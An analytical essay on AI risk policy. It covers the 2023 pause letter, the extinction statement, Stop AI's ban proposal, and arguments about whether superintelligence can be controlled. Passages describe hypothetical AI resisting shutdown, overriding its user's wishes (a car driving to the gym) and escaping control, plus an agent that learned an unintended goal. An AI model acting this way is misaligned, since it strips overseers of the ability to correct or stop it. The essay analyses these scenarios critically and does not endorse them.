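# How impossibility diagnoses and competence diagnoses lead to different AI policy demands

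## Two explanations of AI danger and what each asks of governments

Since 2023, researchers, campaign groups, employees of AI companies and legislators have called on governments to regulate, slow down or ban development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Most of them fear some version of the same outcome, in which people build machines more capable than themselves and can no longer correct or stop them. They disagree about why that would happen. Some think no method could ever keep such a machine safe, so nobody should build one. Others think competent people could keep one safe, but that the companies and governments now in charge are falling short. A third group believes that a solution exists in principle but that today's science is far from it.

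Each of these positions is a diagnosis, an explanation of where the danger comes from. A demand is what people ask a company or a government to do about it. The diagnosis can often be inferred from the demand, but the inference is less reliable than it seems.

Experts disagree about how likely loss of control over AI is. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes it as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The report found that some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others take even human extinction seriously. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 empirical studies of properties that would contribute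 to loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, on whether each test measured what it claimed to measure and whether its results would carry over to real use. Their verdict was "weakly plausible", which grades the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. None of the studies scored high on carrying over to real use, and the models tested dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so every diagnosis still relies heavily on theory.

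### Alignment, control and superintelligence

Superintelligence is the usual name for the AI that people fear. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public appeal published in October 2025, describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) describe how AGI might become superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself, the improved version is better at making improvements, and the cycle speeds up. They grant that this process might run into diminishing returns and stall. Bills and statements define superintelligence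 differently, so what a ban covers depends on the definition it uses.

Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, where the humans may be developers, users or society as a whole. Control is people's ability to influence the system's behaviour, and to adjust or halt it when it acts in unwanted ways. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, defines both terms more abstractly. Control there is one-way, with one system influencing another to get the outcomes it wants. Alignment is a relation among several parties, none of which has to be in command, and each does at least as well by working together as it would if some of them acted selfishly.

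*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) uses the example of a self-driving car to distinguish four kinds of control. Under explicit control, a car told to stop does so at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it uses some common sense and pulls onto the shoulder. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for a command and stops at the gym because it believes the passenger could benefit from a workout. If it is right about the workout and the passenger cannot overrule it, the car is aligned with the passenger's welfare but not under the passenger's control.

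Researchers have already seen the reverse case. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that nobody intended, so it was misaligned. But it was a program in a game, and its makers could stop or retrain it at any time.

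Druzin and colleagues rank these possibilities, with a superintelligence that is both misaligned and out of control as the worst. Control without alignment is better, since people can correct the system when it misbehaves. They consider alignment without control arguably better still, although it would strip humanity of much of its agency. Uuk and colleagues think this last case is impossible because a perfectly aligned system would stay controllable. Much of the dispute comes from different definitions of alignment. Uuk and colleagues mean that a system robustly pursues what its developers intend, which normally includes keeping the ability to switch it off. Druzin and colleagues mean that it promotes human welfare, which might at times require ignoring people who try to switch it off. The distinction matters for policy because people who do not want even a benevolent machine in charge will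 keep objecting after researchers have learned to build one.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that writers on the subject often leave control undefined, and argues that people can lose control through disruption from AI alone, without any AI gaining it.

### The three diagnoses

The impossibility diagnosis is that no method, including those nobody has thought of yet, could keep a superintelligent system aligned or under control. This is a reason for alarm only if people are able to build such a system and imperfect safety is not good enough. Yampolskiy asserts the second condition. He concludes that the best available result is "safer" AI, never completely safe AI, and he holds that there is no such thing as partial safety where the survival of humanity is at stake. The case for alarm depends on that condition because people live with aircraft and reactors that engineers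 cannot make perfectly safe. A proof that nobody can have full control would therefore leave the practical question open unless even a small remaining chance of failure is intolerable.

This claim is stronger than saying that one can't see a solution, though the two are easy to confuse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, wrote that "impossible" can mean either a mathematical proof from stated axioms or "I can't see any way to do that", and that he had always meant the second. He also said that with 200 years to work on the problem and no penalty for failing, he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances of solving it.

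The present-methods diagnosis assumes that alignment has a solution, that current techniques fall far short of it, that companies may build superintelligence before anyone closes the gap, and that there would be no second attempt if the first failed. The assumption about current techniques has the strongest support. According to Bengio and colleagues, no training method yet makes AI systems reliably do what their developers want, and researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. Researchers also cannot give the kind of quantified assurance that regulators often require in mature safety-critical industries. These findings show that there is a gap but not how large it is, so they are consistent with a problem that takes a few years of serious work or one that takes two centuries.

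The competence diagnosis holds that people could build advanced AI safely, but that today's developers, markets or governments are failing to do so. Yampolskiy quotes one optimist about the engineering, a writer named Baumann, who put the probability of successful alignment at about 90 per cent, or about 80 per cent after allowing for the views of others. But Baumann expected large resources to go to the problem if and when it became apparent, and he meant only alignment with a system's operators. A reader who shares his view of the engineering but doubts that the resources will come, or distrusts the operators, holds the competence diagnosis.

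People who hold the competence diagnosis disagree about who is failing. Some blame the developer, saying that a particular firm or its leadership hides or neglects risks that a better one would handle. An AI company knows what data it used, what safety problems came up during development and how its models performed in internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues observe that much of this information stays inside the company.

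Others blame the market. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, while carelessness often costs it no money because many of the harms fall on outsiders. Druzin and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party has a reason to race although all would gain more from cooperating. Replacing the chief executive would change little, because the successor would face the same rivals.

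The failure may also lie with the state. Bengio and colleagues note that AI capabilities improve from month to month while major legislation typically takes years, and that some institutions struggle to build the technical capacity to engage with the research. States also compete with one another, so a government that regards AI as a strategic asset and suspects that other countries are taking fewer precautions has its own motive to be lenient about safety.

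### From a diagnosis to a demand

A diagnosis leads to a policy demand only when combined with a belief about the remedy, and supporters often leave that belief unstated.

| Diagnosis | Demand it suggests | Extra premise it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Impossibility | A permanent prohibition, meaning a ban with no condition for ending it | States can enforce the ban everywhere and indefinitely |
| Present methods | A pause, meaning a halt that ends on a date or when a stated condition holds | Research can close the gap during the halt, and somebody can recognise a solution |
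| Competence: the developer fails | Disclosure duties, outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, different owners or directors | Regulators or new leaders would judge better than the present ones |
| Competence: the market fails | Rules that bind all competitors at once | The rules reach every serious competitor, including those abroad |
| Competence: the state fails | Expert agencies, quicker procedures, international agreements | Governments are able and willing to repair their own weaknesses |

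Enforcement is the hardest of these premises, since one successful evader could undo a worldwide ban. Druzin and colleagues contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which require sophisticated knowledge and whose manufacture others can monitor. They argue that the ability to contain AI's spread is limited because AI is code and the barriers to entry are falling. Someone who believes that control is impossible and that some developers would evade a ban may have nothing better to ask for than delay. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, is more hopeful. In a passage that Yampolskiy reproduces, he argues that discovering the alignment problem to be impossible would make it more likely that everyone could coordinate, since no one wants to build an unaligned system. That seems right, but it depends on developers believing the discovery, and because experts are divided, any developer who would rather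 not believe it can find experts who agree.

The premise about regulators has a weakness too. The information gap that makes outsiders distrust a company also leaves a regulator poorly informed, and a regulator may lack staff who could use the information even if they had it. A critic who considers both the company and the state incompetent cannot solve the problem by moving responsibility from one to the other. Such a critic may ask for a stronger state first, or may join the people who want a halt, even without believing that alignment is especially hard.

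People also disagree about who bears the burden of proof, and could do so even if they agreed on every technical question. Yampolskiy puts the burden on the optimists. He argues that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and that nobody has done so for the control of superintelligence. Druzin and colleagues rely on the precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing preventive measures when harm may be grave or irreversible. They conclude that states have a duty to regulate AI. Uuk and colleagues also refuse to treat weak evidence as a reason for inaction, but they recommend sustained investment in better testing, without dismissal or short-term alarm.

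### Four questions for every case

Demands range from a single company's rules for its staff to a worldwide treaty. Four questions make them comparable:

1. What do the supporters want to stop or change? They may object to all training of models above a certain size, to superintelligence alone, or to the conduct of one firm. A complaint about one firm's conduct fits a competence diagnosis far better than it fits an impossibility diagnosis.
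2. Who must act? A voluntary promise by one company is a poor answer to a race, because its rivals can carry on.
3. For how long? A fixed term gives time to prepare, and makes little sense to anyone who thinks that no preparation could ever suffice.
4. What would end it? The answer is the lifting condition, and it often comes closest to naming what the supporters think is missing.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably", together with strong public buy-in. It does not specify who should impose the prohibition, and it gives no date. The consensus requirement suits someone who accepts the present-methods diagnosis. Someone who believes safety is impossible can also sign, expecting that scientists will never reach such a consensus. Public buy-in is a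 different sort of requirement, because voters might reject a machine that every scientist had certified as safe.

### One demand, several grounds

Voters could refuse for many reasons. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, which announced the statement, lists economic displacement and disempowerment first, followed by lost freedoms and civil liberties, the erosion of dignity and human control, national security, and finally human extinction. A trade unionist who expects alignment to go smoothly could support the ban to save jobs. A civil libertarian could support it out of worry that successful alignment would make the danger worse, because perfectly obedient machines would concentrate power in their owners' hands.

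Some people object on principle even to aligned superintelligence. *Against Agents as an Approach to Aligned Transformative AI*, a short essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, appeals to the value of human autonomy to argue that creating superintelligent agents, aligned or not, would very likely be a kind of existential catastrophe. Its conclusion resembles that of the impossibility diagnosis, but the essay grants from the start that alignment succeeds.

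A predicted diagnosis can therefore be wrong, since a demand is evidence of a diagnosis but doesn't prove it. The inference can also fail in the other direction, when people who are pessimistic about the technical problem make moderate demands. Druzin and colleagues call the control problem "possibly intractable" and warn that humanity may get only one chance at it. They still ask for regulation, partly because they judge the benefits of AI too great for people to forgo its development.

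## The six-month pause letter of March 2023 and its critics

The best-known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. The institute, a think tank founded in 2014, tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. Its staff drafted the letter in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories saw the text only when the institute asked them to sign. The letter had 27,565 signatories by 5 May, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

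### What the letter asked for

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI firm Hugging Face, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "more powerful" has no agreed unit. The institute answered in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. But OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4. *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), the institute's policy brief that April, relied on an outside estimate that GPT-4 had taken about 700 per cent more training compute than the next closest model. If the estimate was right, the pause would have affected very few companies, as the institute intended, but anyone enforcing it would have needed OpenAI to disclose how much compute GPT-4 had taken.

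The letter called for a "public and verifiable" pause that included all key actors, but it did not explain how anyone would verify it. If the companies could not arrange a pause quickly, governments were to "step in and institute a moratorium", though the letter did not name the governments or the laws they might use.

The letter called for companies and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors checking compliance. The protocols were meant to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for developers to help policymakers establish new regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and of large computing facilities, watermarks for synthetic media, certification, liability for harm, public funding of safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. The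 Future of Life Institute acknowledged in its FAQs that the work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

It is unclear what would have ended the pause. Six months was a minimum, and the letter also says that powerful systems should be developed only once people are confident that their effects will be positive and their risks manageable. In the April brief, the Future of Life Institute described the demand as a pause until laboratories have protocols ensuring that their systems are safe beyond a reasonable doubt. That is a strict condition for ending a pause. Bengio and colleagues still reported in 2026 that researchers cannot give quantified assurances of safety, so a pause on those terms could have lasted for years.

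### Where the letter puts the blame

The letter said that the planning and management advanced AI calls for "is not happening", and that laboratories were "locked in an out-of-control race". In the FAQs, the Future of Life Institute went further, supposing that the companies would themselves like a pause but feel competitive pressure to carry on, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. This is the market version of the competence diagnosis, and a pause fits it because a halt that binds every competitor puts none of them at a disadvantage. By listing regulators and auditors still to be created, the letter also faulted the state.

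The drafters also warned that laboratories were building "digital minds" that no one, "not even their creators", could "understand, predict, or reliably control", which fits the present-methods diagnosis better. Yet they treated this as a gap for research to close, and nothing in the text suggests that control is impossible. They asked for work on making existing systems more interpretable and better aligned, and they promised "a flourishing future with AI".

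The precedent the institute chose in its FAQs fits this optimism. In the 1970s biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA because of possible hazards. At the Asilomar conference of 1975 they and government experts prohibited some experiments and designed rules for the rest, and the field went on to make great progress. A footnote to the letter lists other technologies that society has paused, including human cloning and eugenics. Those are poor models for a six-month halt, because hardly anyone expects eugenics, for example, to resume.

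The drafters also wrote that some decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", including whether to develop nonhuman minds that might replace people and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. This objection is about who decides, and it would apply even if the engineering went perfectly.

### Why people signed

Some signatories did not share the letter's diagnosis. The Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories includes Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that nobody can fully control a superintelligence, and Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Someone who believes the problem is unsolvable would not expect six months to solve it, but may still prefer a delay to none, or want to establish that a halt is possible.

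For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 of the signatories. The study was a course paper without peer review, and its sample was small and self-selected, so its proportions are weak evidence about the thousands of other signatories. It does show that some people signed despite disagreeing with the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Almost none of the 37 had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes raised in parts of the letter.

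These signatories agreed that AI was developing too fast, and several blamed competition. "This is all happening because of competition," said Phillip Isola, who studies machine learning at MIT. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan thought a pause was unlikely, partly because no company trusted the others to observe it. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, hoped the letter would give companies some cover for being cautious. Others doubted governments, which John Edwards said generally don't understand technology except as a source of tax revenue. Benjamin Rosman hinted at the present-methods diagnosis when he worried that people might have only one chance to get this technology right, whereas software developers are used to releasing a product and revising it.

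### Two opposed replies

The letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by researchers who did not welcome the citation. Their reply, DAIR (2023), which the Distributed AI Research Institute published on 31 March, calls the talk of powerful digital minds "fearmongering and AI hype". It attributes the harm to what companies were already doing: exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale, filling the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," the researchers wrote. They asked for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model architectures, to make clear when people are encountering synthetic media, and to answer for their products' output. They also wanted the people most affected, such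 as gig workers and artists, to have a say.

A pause would have done little for those people, because the institute had exempted every system already on the market. The authors also rejected the idea that AI development is a race in which the only choice is how fast to run. They saw it as a series of decisions driven by profit, which regulation could change however fast development went.

The letter does address some ongoing harms, although they charged that it addressed none. It asks whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda, and it proposes watermarks, which they also endorsed. They were right that it omits the treatment of workers and the taking of data. In FAQs issued the same day as their reply, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged present harms such as discrimination and the concentration of economic power, and denied that anyone had to choose between the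 two sets of concerns.

The reply makes it harder to infer a diagnosis from a demand. One would expect people who fear superintelligence and blame the developers to demand disclosure and liability, and liability is on the institute's own list. Here the same measures come from people who consider that fear a distraction. Like those who hold the competence diagnosis, they have a low opinion of the companies, but they don't share the concern about superintelligence.

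In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) called a six-month pause better than no moratorium but declined to sign the letter because it asked for "too little". His colleague Soares had signed it. In a passage that Futurism quoted, Yudkowsky allowed that people could "in principle" survive creating something much smarter than themselves, given new scientific insights, which is the present-methods diagnosis.

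Other critics thought a pause was unworkable. Mollman (2023) collected several of their objections in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had left Google that spring to warn about AI, said that if research stopped in America, it would happen in China. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called it a collective action problem. Hinton was as alarmed as many of the signatories but disagreed with them about whether a halt could hold. The Future of Life Institute answered that six months is too short for other countries to catch up. But that answer depends on the pause ending after six months, so it fails for the open-ended halt described in the April brief.

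### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement declares only that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, none of whom appears among the prominent names on the pause letter. Hinton also signed, as did Bill Gates, another critic of the pause.

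The statement was deliberately short. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, that a longer statement can lose its core message and that "people might object to small details". Meyer also recalled that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had faulted the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The new statement did not call for a pause, so neither Altman nor Yudkowsky, who had found the pause too small, could object to it on those grounds. Yudkowsky told Fast Company for *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI* that the sentence "sounds true" whether one thinks the problem is more or less under control or expects AGI to kill everyone by default, and called it "a tent large enough to include me".

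People with very different views could support the sentence because it leaves out both why AI might cause extinction and what anyone should do about it. A person who thinks superintelligence can never be controlled can read "mitigating" as never building it. Someone who believes that a solution exists but lies beyond current techniques can read it as a halt while researchers look for one. A critic of the market can take it to mean rules for all competitors, and a chief executive who considers his rivals careless can take it as a reason to spend more on his own company's safety research and stay ahead of them. The sentence also covers extinction risks that involve no loss of control, such as a terrorist using a perfectly obedient AI to design a pathogen.

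In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks called for guardrails, new institutions and international cooperation on the scale of the effort against nuclear war. He left these remedies out of the one-sentence statement that people signed, and told a colleague of Meyer's that he hoped the statement would inspire further thought about policy.

Meyer suspected that the lack of detail attracted the executives, since the statement made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do with it. That is plausible, and it makes their signatures weak evidence of which policies they would accept. But campaigners could afterwards cite the companies' own leaders on the danger. The statement left out people who reject the emphasis on extinction. Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper, wrote that the concern should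 be the real harms done by corporations and the people in them, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films.

### After the six months

No pause took place. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported in September that work on advanced AI was "still charging ahead", and that the organisers had lost the fight for a pause but might be winning a longer one over the speed of AI. By then the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from technology companies, and the British government was preparing a summit on the most advanced systems. Over the following six months, President Biden signed an executive order directing developers to share safety test results with the government, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety at the British summit, and the European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act.

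It is hard to know how much of this the letter caused. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and ChatGPT's popularity would have drawn politicians' attention anyway. In one of the few direct links on record, the Future of Life Institute itself reported that UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, used the letter to press member states for faster progress on its AI ethics principles. Reiner told Struckman and Kupiec that he thought companies had slowed down, though he admitted nobody could know.

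The organisers judged the letter by its effect on debate. In an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that he had never expected an immediate pause and that his key goal had been to make people feel safe discussing one. He cited Senate hearings and a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. Tegmark had an obvious reason to say this after failing to get a pause, and in March the institute had described a pause by the racing companies as its "central hope". But others had said much the same before the six months were up. Musk told an audience in June, as Mollman reported, that he hadn't thought anyone would agree to the pause and had wanted to put his view on record. If many signatories did not expect anyone to meet the demand, its exact terms are poor evidence of what they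 believed would work.

Some signatories were less satisfied. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the psychologist Gary Marcus complained that there had been much talk and "lots of photo opportunities" but no new laws, and that no major company had committed to revealing its training data. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter's authors were "virtue signaling" and had damaged their credibility with the developers whose cooperation they needed. Two years later, the news site The Decoder concluded in *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* that the letter had not affected the industry's pace.

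The institute's demand changed as well. The letter had addressed laboratories first and governments only as a fallback. A year later, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the leading developers had shown that they were committed primarily to speed and competitive advantage, and that safety would "have to be imposed from the outside". He still thought the task achievable. His model was the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator that made air travel safe enough to become routine, and he wanted investment in narrower systems that people could control. Tegmark asked for a regulator like the agency that approves medicines, so that companies would have to prove a system safe before selling it. He also dropped the six-month term. According to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter*, he now wanted models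 more powerful than the existing ones put on hold until they met agreed safety standards, and expected that negotiating the standards would itself cause the pause.

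## Stop AI and the demand for a permanent ban

Stop AI, a small protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent halt, whereas the one Tegmark proposed would end once models met agreed safety standards. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started the group in 2024 after a period in PauseAI, a larger movement that asks for a conditional pause. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the groups split over tactics. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American organisation, said she had expelled the pair because they favoured illegal civil disobedience.

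### What the group proposes

In a proposal written in August 2024 and revised in February 2025, Stop AI calls on governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as an AI more intelligent and more economically productive than any one person across all domains. The ban would start at AGI rather than superintelligence because the group expects AGI to quickly improve itself into something nobody could turn off.

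Stop AI argues that no experiment can show that such a system will stay safe forever, "so we should never build it". The premise is correct, but it holds for any technology, including bridges, because tests cover only a limited period and range of conditions. The conclusion therefore depends on demanding proof of permanent safety, which the group does because it thinks failure would mean extinction. In its view, even a cure for cancer would not justify the risk. In a July 2025 press release, Stop AI (2025) placed the burden of proving "absolute safety" on the developers.

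Stop AI asks governments to shut down all work on general-purpose models and destroy the models that exist. It counts a model as general-purpose if it is at least as capable as GPT-4, so the ban would cover products already on sale. Governments would first destroy every neural network whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which the group estimates is roughly what GPT-4 took. The group expects that limit to become obsolete, because developers with better algorithms need less computation for the same result. A permanent ban, unlike a six-month pause, has to account for every future improvement, so the group also proposes a pre-emptive cap of 10¹² FLOP, ten trillion times lower.

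To show how much the lower cap would allow, the group compares it with Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011 and ran at 80 teraFLOPs, or 80 trillion operations per second. But the cap limits the total number of operations used in training, and a training run at Watson's speed would reach it in an eightieth of a second. Taken literally, the cap would leave almost no room for neural networks, although the group says it wants to allow some specialised tools. The group would prefer to phase out systems above the cap slowly so that infrastructure does not collapse, but it would accept a collapse if it had to choose between that and extinction.

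Governments would also disband every company that works solely on general-purpose AI, along with the relevant divisions of other companies. They would track computer hardware as they track supplies for nuclear weapons, and cut off anyone who tried to build a general-purpose model.

Other demands from Stop AI have little to do with control. The group would ban all AI-generated images, video, audio and text, and would let the members of a profession vote to keep an AI tool out of their work. Its reasons are deepfakes, scams, copyright and jobs. Someone who expected AI to remain perfectly obedient could support all of these bans.

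### Regulators who must believe control is impossible

The proposal also includes a new US federal agency to protect people from AI. Its staff must not profit from AI, and they must understand the technology well enough that they don't need companies to explain it. Both rules address a competence problem. Stop AI complains that companies produce new systems faster than officials, "who are often AI novices", can follow them.

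The rule it calls most important is that the staff "must believe the AI Control Problem is impossible to solve". It argues that anyone who believed otherwise would fail to take the steps that a permanent ban requires.

Stop AI's proposal makes belief in impossibility a condition of employment. This is its most telling clause because it states the diagnosis outright. Without it, the demand for a permanent ban could come from someone who thinks the problem is solvable but will never trust any institution to solve it, or from someone who objects even to a benevolent superintelligence.

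The clause would also prevent the agency from deciding that a developer had solved the problem and recommending an end to the ban, since Stop AI would hire only people who believe that no solution is possible. This is consistent with the group's reasoning, because if no solution can exist, an official who thinks she has found one is making a mistake that might kill everyone. But the agency would have trouble persuading anyone else that a new method had failed, because it would have chosen its staff for that conclusion. The rule would also shrink the pool of people with the technical knowledge that Stop AI requires, because experts disagree about whether control is possible.

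### What the impossibility arguments show

Stop AI mostly asserts that control is impossible rather than arguing for it. The longest case comes from Yampolskiy, who argues that people cannot fully explain, predict or control advanced AI. In *On Controllability of AI*, he analyses the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he reasons that whoever solved that problem could handle the simpler ones. But a proof that the worst case has no solution would leave the simpler cases open, and he sets those aside for future work. He also grants that a fixed tic-tac-toe program, which anyone can check line by line, is fully controllable, explainable and safe. GPT-4 falls between these extremes. His argument applies to it only if such models lead to the worst case, as Stop AI believes they could.

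The argument about explanation and prediction starts from today's models, which even their developers understand poorly. If people cannot explain or predict these models, the argument goes, they will do worse with smarter ones, and they cannot control what they don't understand. There is good evidence that current models are poorly understood, but the rest is extrapolation, because researchers might learn to interpret such systems or build ones that are easier to interpret. Control also doesn't always require prediction. A chess player cannot predict the moves of a stronger program but can still switch it off. Yampolskiy, however, is worried about a machine that could anticipate being switched off, which a chess program cannot do.

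Yampolskiy has another argument that would apply however well people understood the machine. If people stay in charge, they may give contradictory or malicious orders, and if the machine is in charge, they have no control. He concludes that people cannot have both control and safety. This conclusion depends partly on his definition of the control problem, which counts human misuse of an obedient machine as a failure to solve it. The argument also doesn't show that the machine would be deadly, and Yampolskiy himself says that losing control to AI "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk".

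He also reproduces another writer's proof that no one can control all advanced AI at once. Even if a developer builds a system and proves it safe, someone else can distribute a copy without the safeguards or build an unsafe system independently. One safe system therefore would not protect the world, but people could evade a ban in the same way.

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), by the computer scientist Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, makes the most mathematical argument. It considers a containment program that would inspect any other program before it runs and block it if it would harm people. To do this perfectly, the containment program would need a checker that always finishes and always answers correctly. But for any harmless calculation, someone could write a new program that runs the calculation and then harms people once it finishes. The new program causes harm exactly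 when the calculation finishes, so the checker's verdict would reveal whether the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every calculation, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

The proof is sound, but it applies to ordinary software as much as to superintelligence, and it rules out only a checker that is right about every possible program. A checker could instead approve only the programs it can prove safe and block the rest. It would block many harmless programs but never pass a harmful one. Engineers can also write a particular program so that they can prove things about it, such as a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

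Defenders of the impossibility view reply that nobody writes out the logic of a large neural network line by line. Training produces billions of numbers, and no one knows how to derive a safety proof from them. A proof would also need an exact definition of harm to people and a reliable model of the world in which the system acts. If the system rewrote itself, the proof would have to cover all its successors too. These difficulties may be insurmountable, but the theorem about checkers doesn't show that they are.

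In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky says an impossibility proof would have to show either that an AI cannot keep its decision-making stable through many rounds of self-modification with a low total chance of failure, or that no one can tie its decisions to the results its programmers want. The theorem shows neither. Yudkowsky also points out that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone might ever think of, so a single working design would refute it.

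Tam Hunt, a scholar of philosophy and neuroscience at the University of California, Santa Barbara, brought the argument to a wider audience in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. "We now know there is no solution," he wrote, citing Yampolskiy. Hunt adds that imperfect safeguards won't do, because no safeguard is certain to work and a superintelligence will find and exploit the smallest flaw. This is a serious objection to containing a hostile machine, but a weaker one to alignment, because a machine that shared its makers' aims would have no reason to look for flaws. Alignment could also go slightly wrong, and Hunt gives no argument about how much error would be fatal.

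Hunt's demand is milder than his diagnosis. He asks for a worldwide pause in frontier development while people hold a "collective debate", not a permanent ban. Yampolskiy is less certain than Hunt, and might not qualify for a job at Stop AI on a strict reading of its hiring rule. He told Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of aligned and controllable AI from 1 per cent to perhaps 2. Hunt thought an increase from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely.

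### From "cannot be proved safe" to "never build"

Even if nobody can ever prove that an advanced AI will remain safe, it isn't necessarily dangerous. People already accept medicines and aircraft without such proof. Jan Leike, then in charge of AI safety at OpenAI, made this point to Hunt, saying that nothing in the real world is perfect and that the question is whether a safeguard is "good enough".

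Stop AI answers that extinction is irreversible. Regulators can withdraw a bad drug and investigators can learn from a crash, but nobody would be left to learn from this mistake. That justifies a much stricter standard than aviation's, but not an infinitely strict one, which would rule out every course of action. No one can prove that humanity will survive forever without AGI either, since advanced AI might have helped against a pandemic or some other disaster. A supporter of the ban can reply that those who introduce a new danger carry the burden of proof, but that doesn't establish how much evidence is enough.

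One of Stop AI's own organisers accepted a looser standard. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the organiser wrote that people should not develop AGI without a sound model showing that it won't kill everyone, or at least a guarantee that the long-term risk is below "some reasonably tiny" threshold. This standard is easier to defend than a demand for absolute safety. But developers could in principle meet a threshold, so a ban based on it would be permanent only if nobody could ever meet it.

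Stop AI's press release put the probability that AGI would cause human extinction above 99 per cent because no one can prove it safe. The group's organiser admitted that going from a lack of proof to near-certain extinction was a "reasoning leap", and gave two arguments to support it. The first was that complex machinery eventually fails in unexpected ways, and over a long enough time the failures add up to near-certain extinction. The second was that the machines would evolve, because components that get themselves copied more often become more common. Over time the machines would reshape the environment to suit themselves, whatever goals their designers had given them, and hardware tolerates temperatures and chemicals that kill people.

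The claim about accumulating failures depends on how the risk changes over time. If a fatal failure has the same probability *p* every year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, that chance reaches 99 per cent after about 4,600 years. But if the risk started at 0.1 per cent and halved every year, the total would never exceed 0.2 per cent. A long duration therefore isn't enough to make a fatal failure nearly certain. The argument also needs the premise that control won't improve fast enough, which the evolutionary story is supposed to provide.

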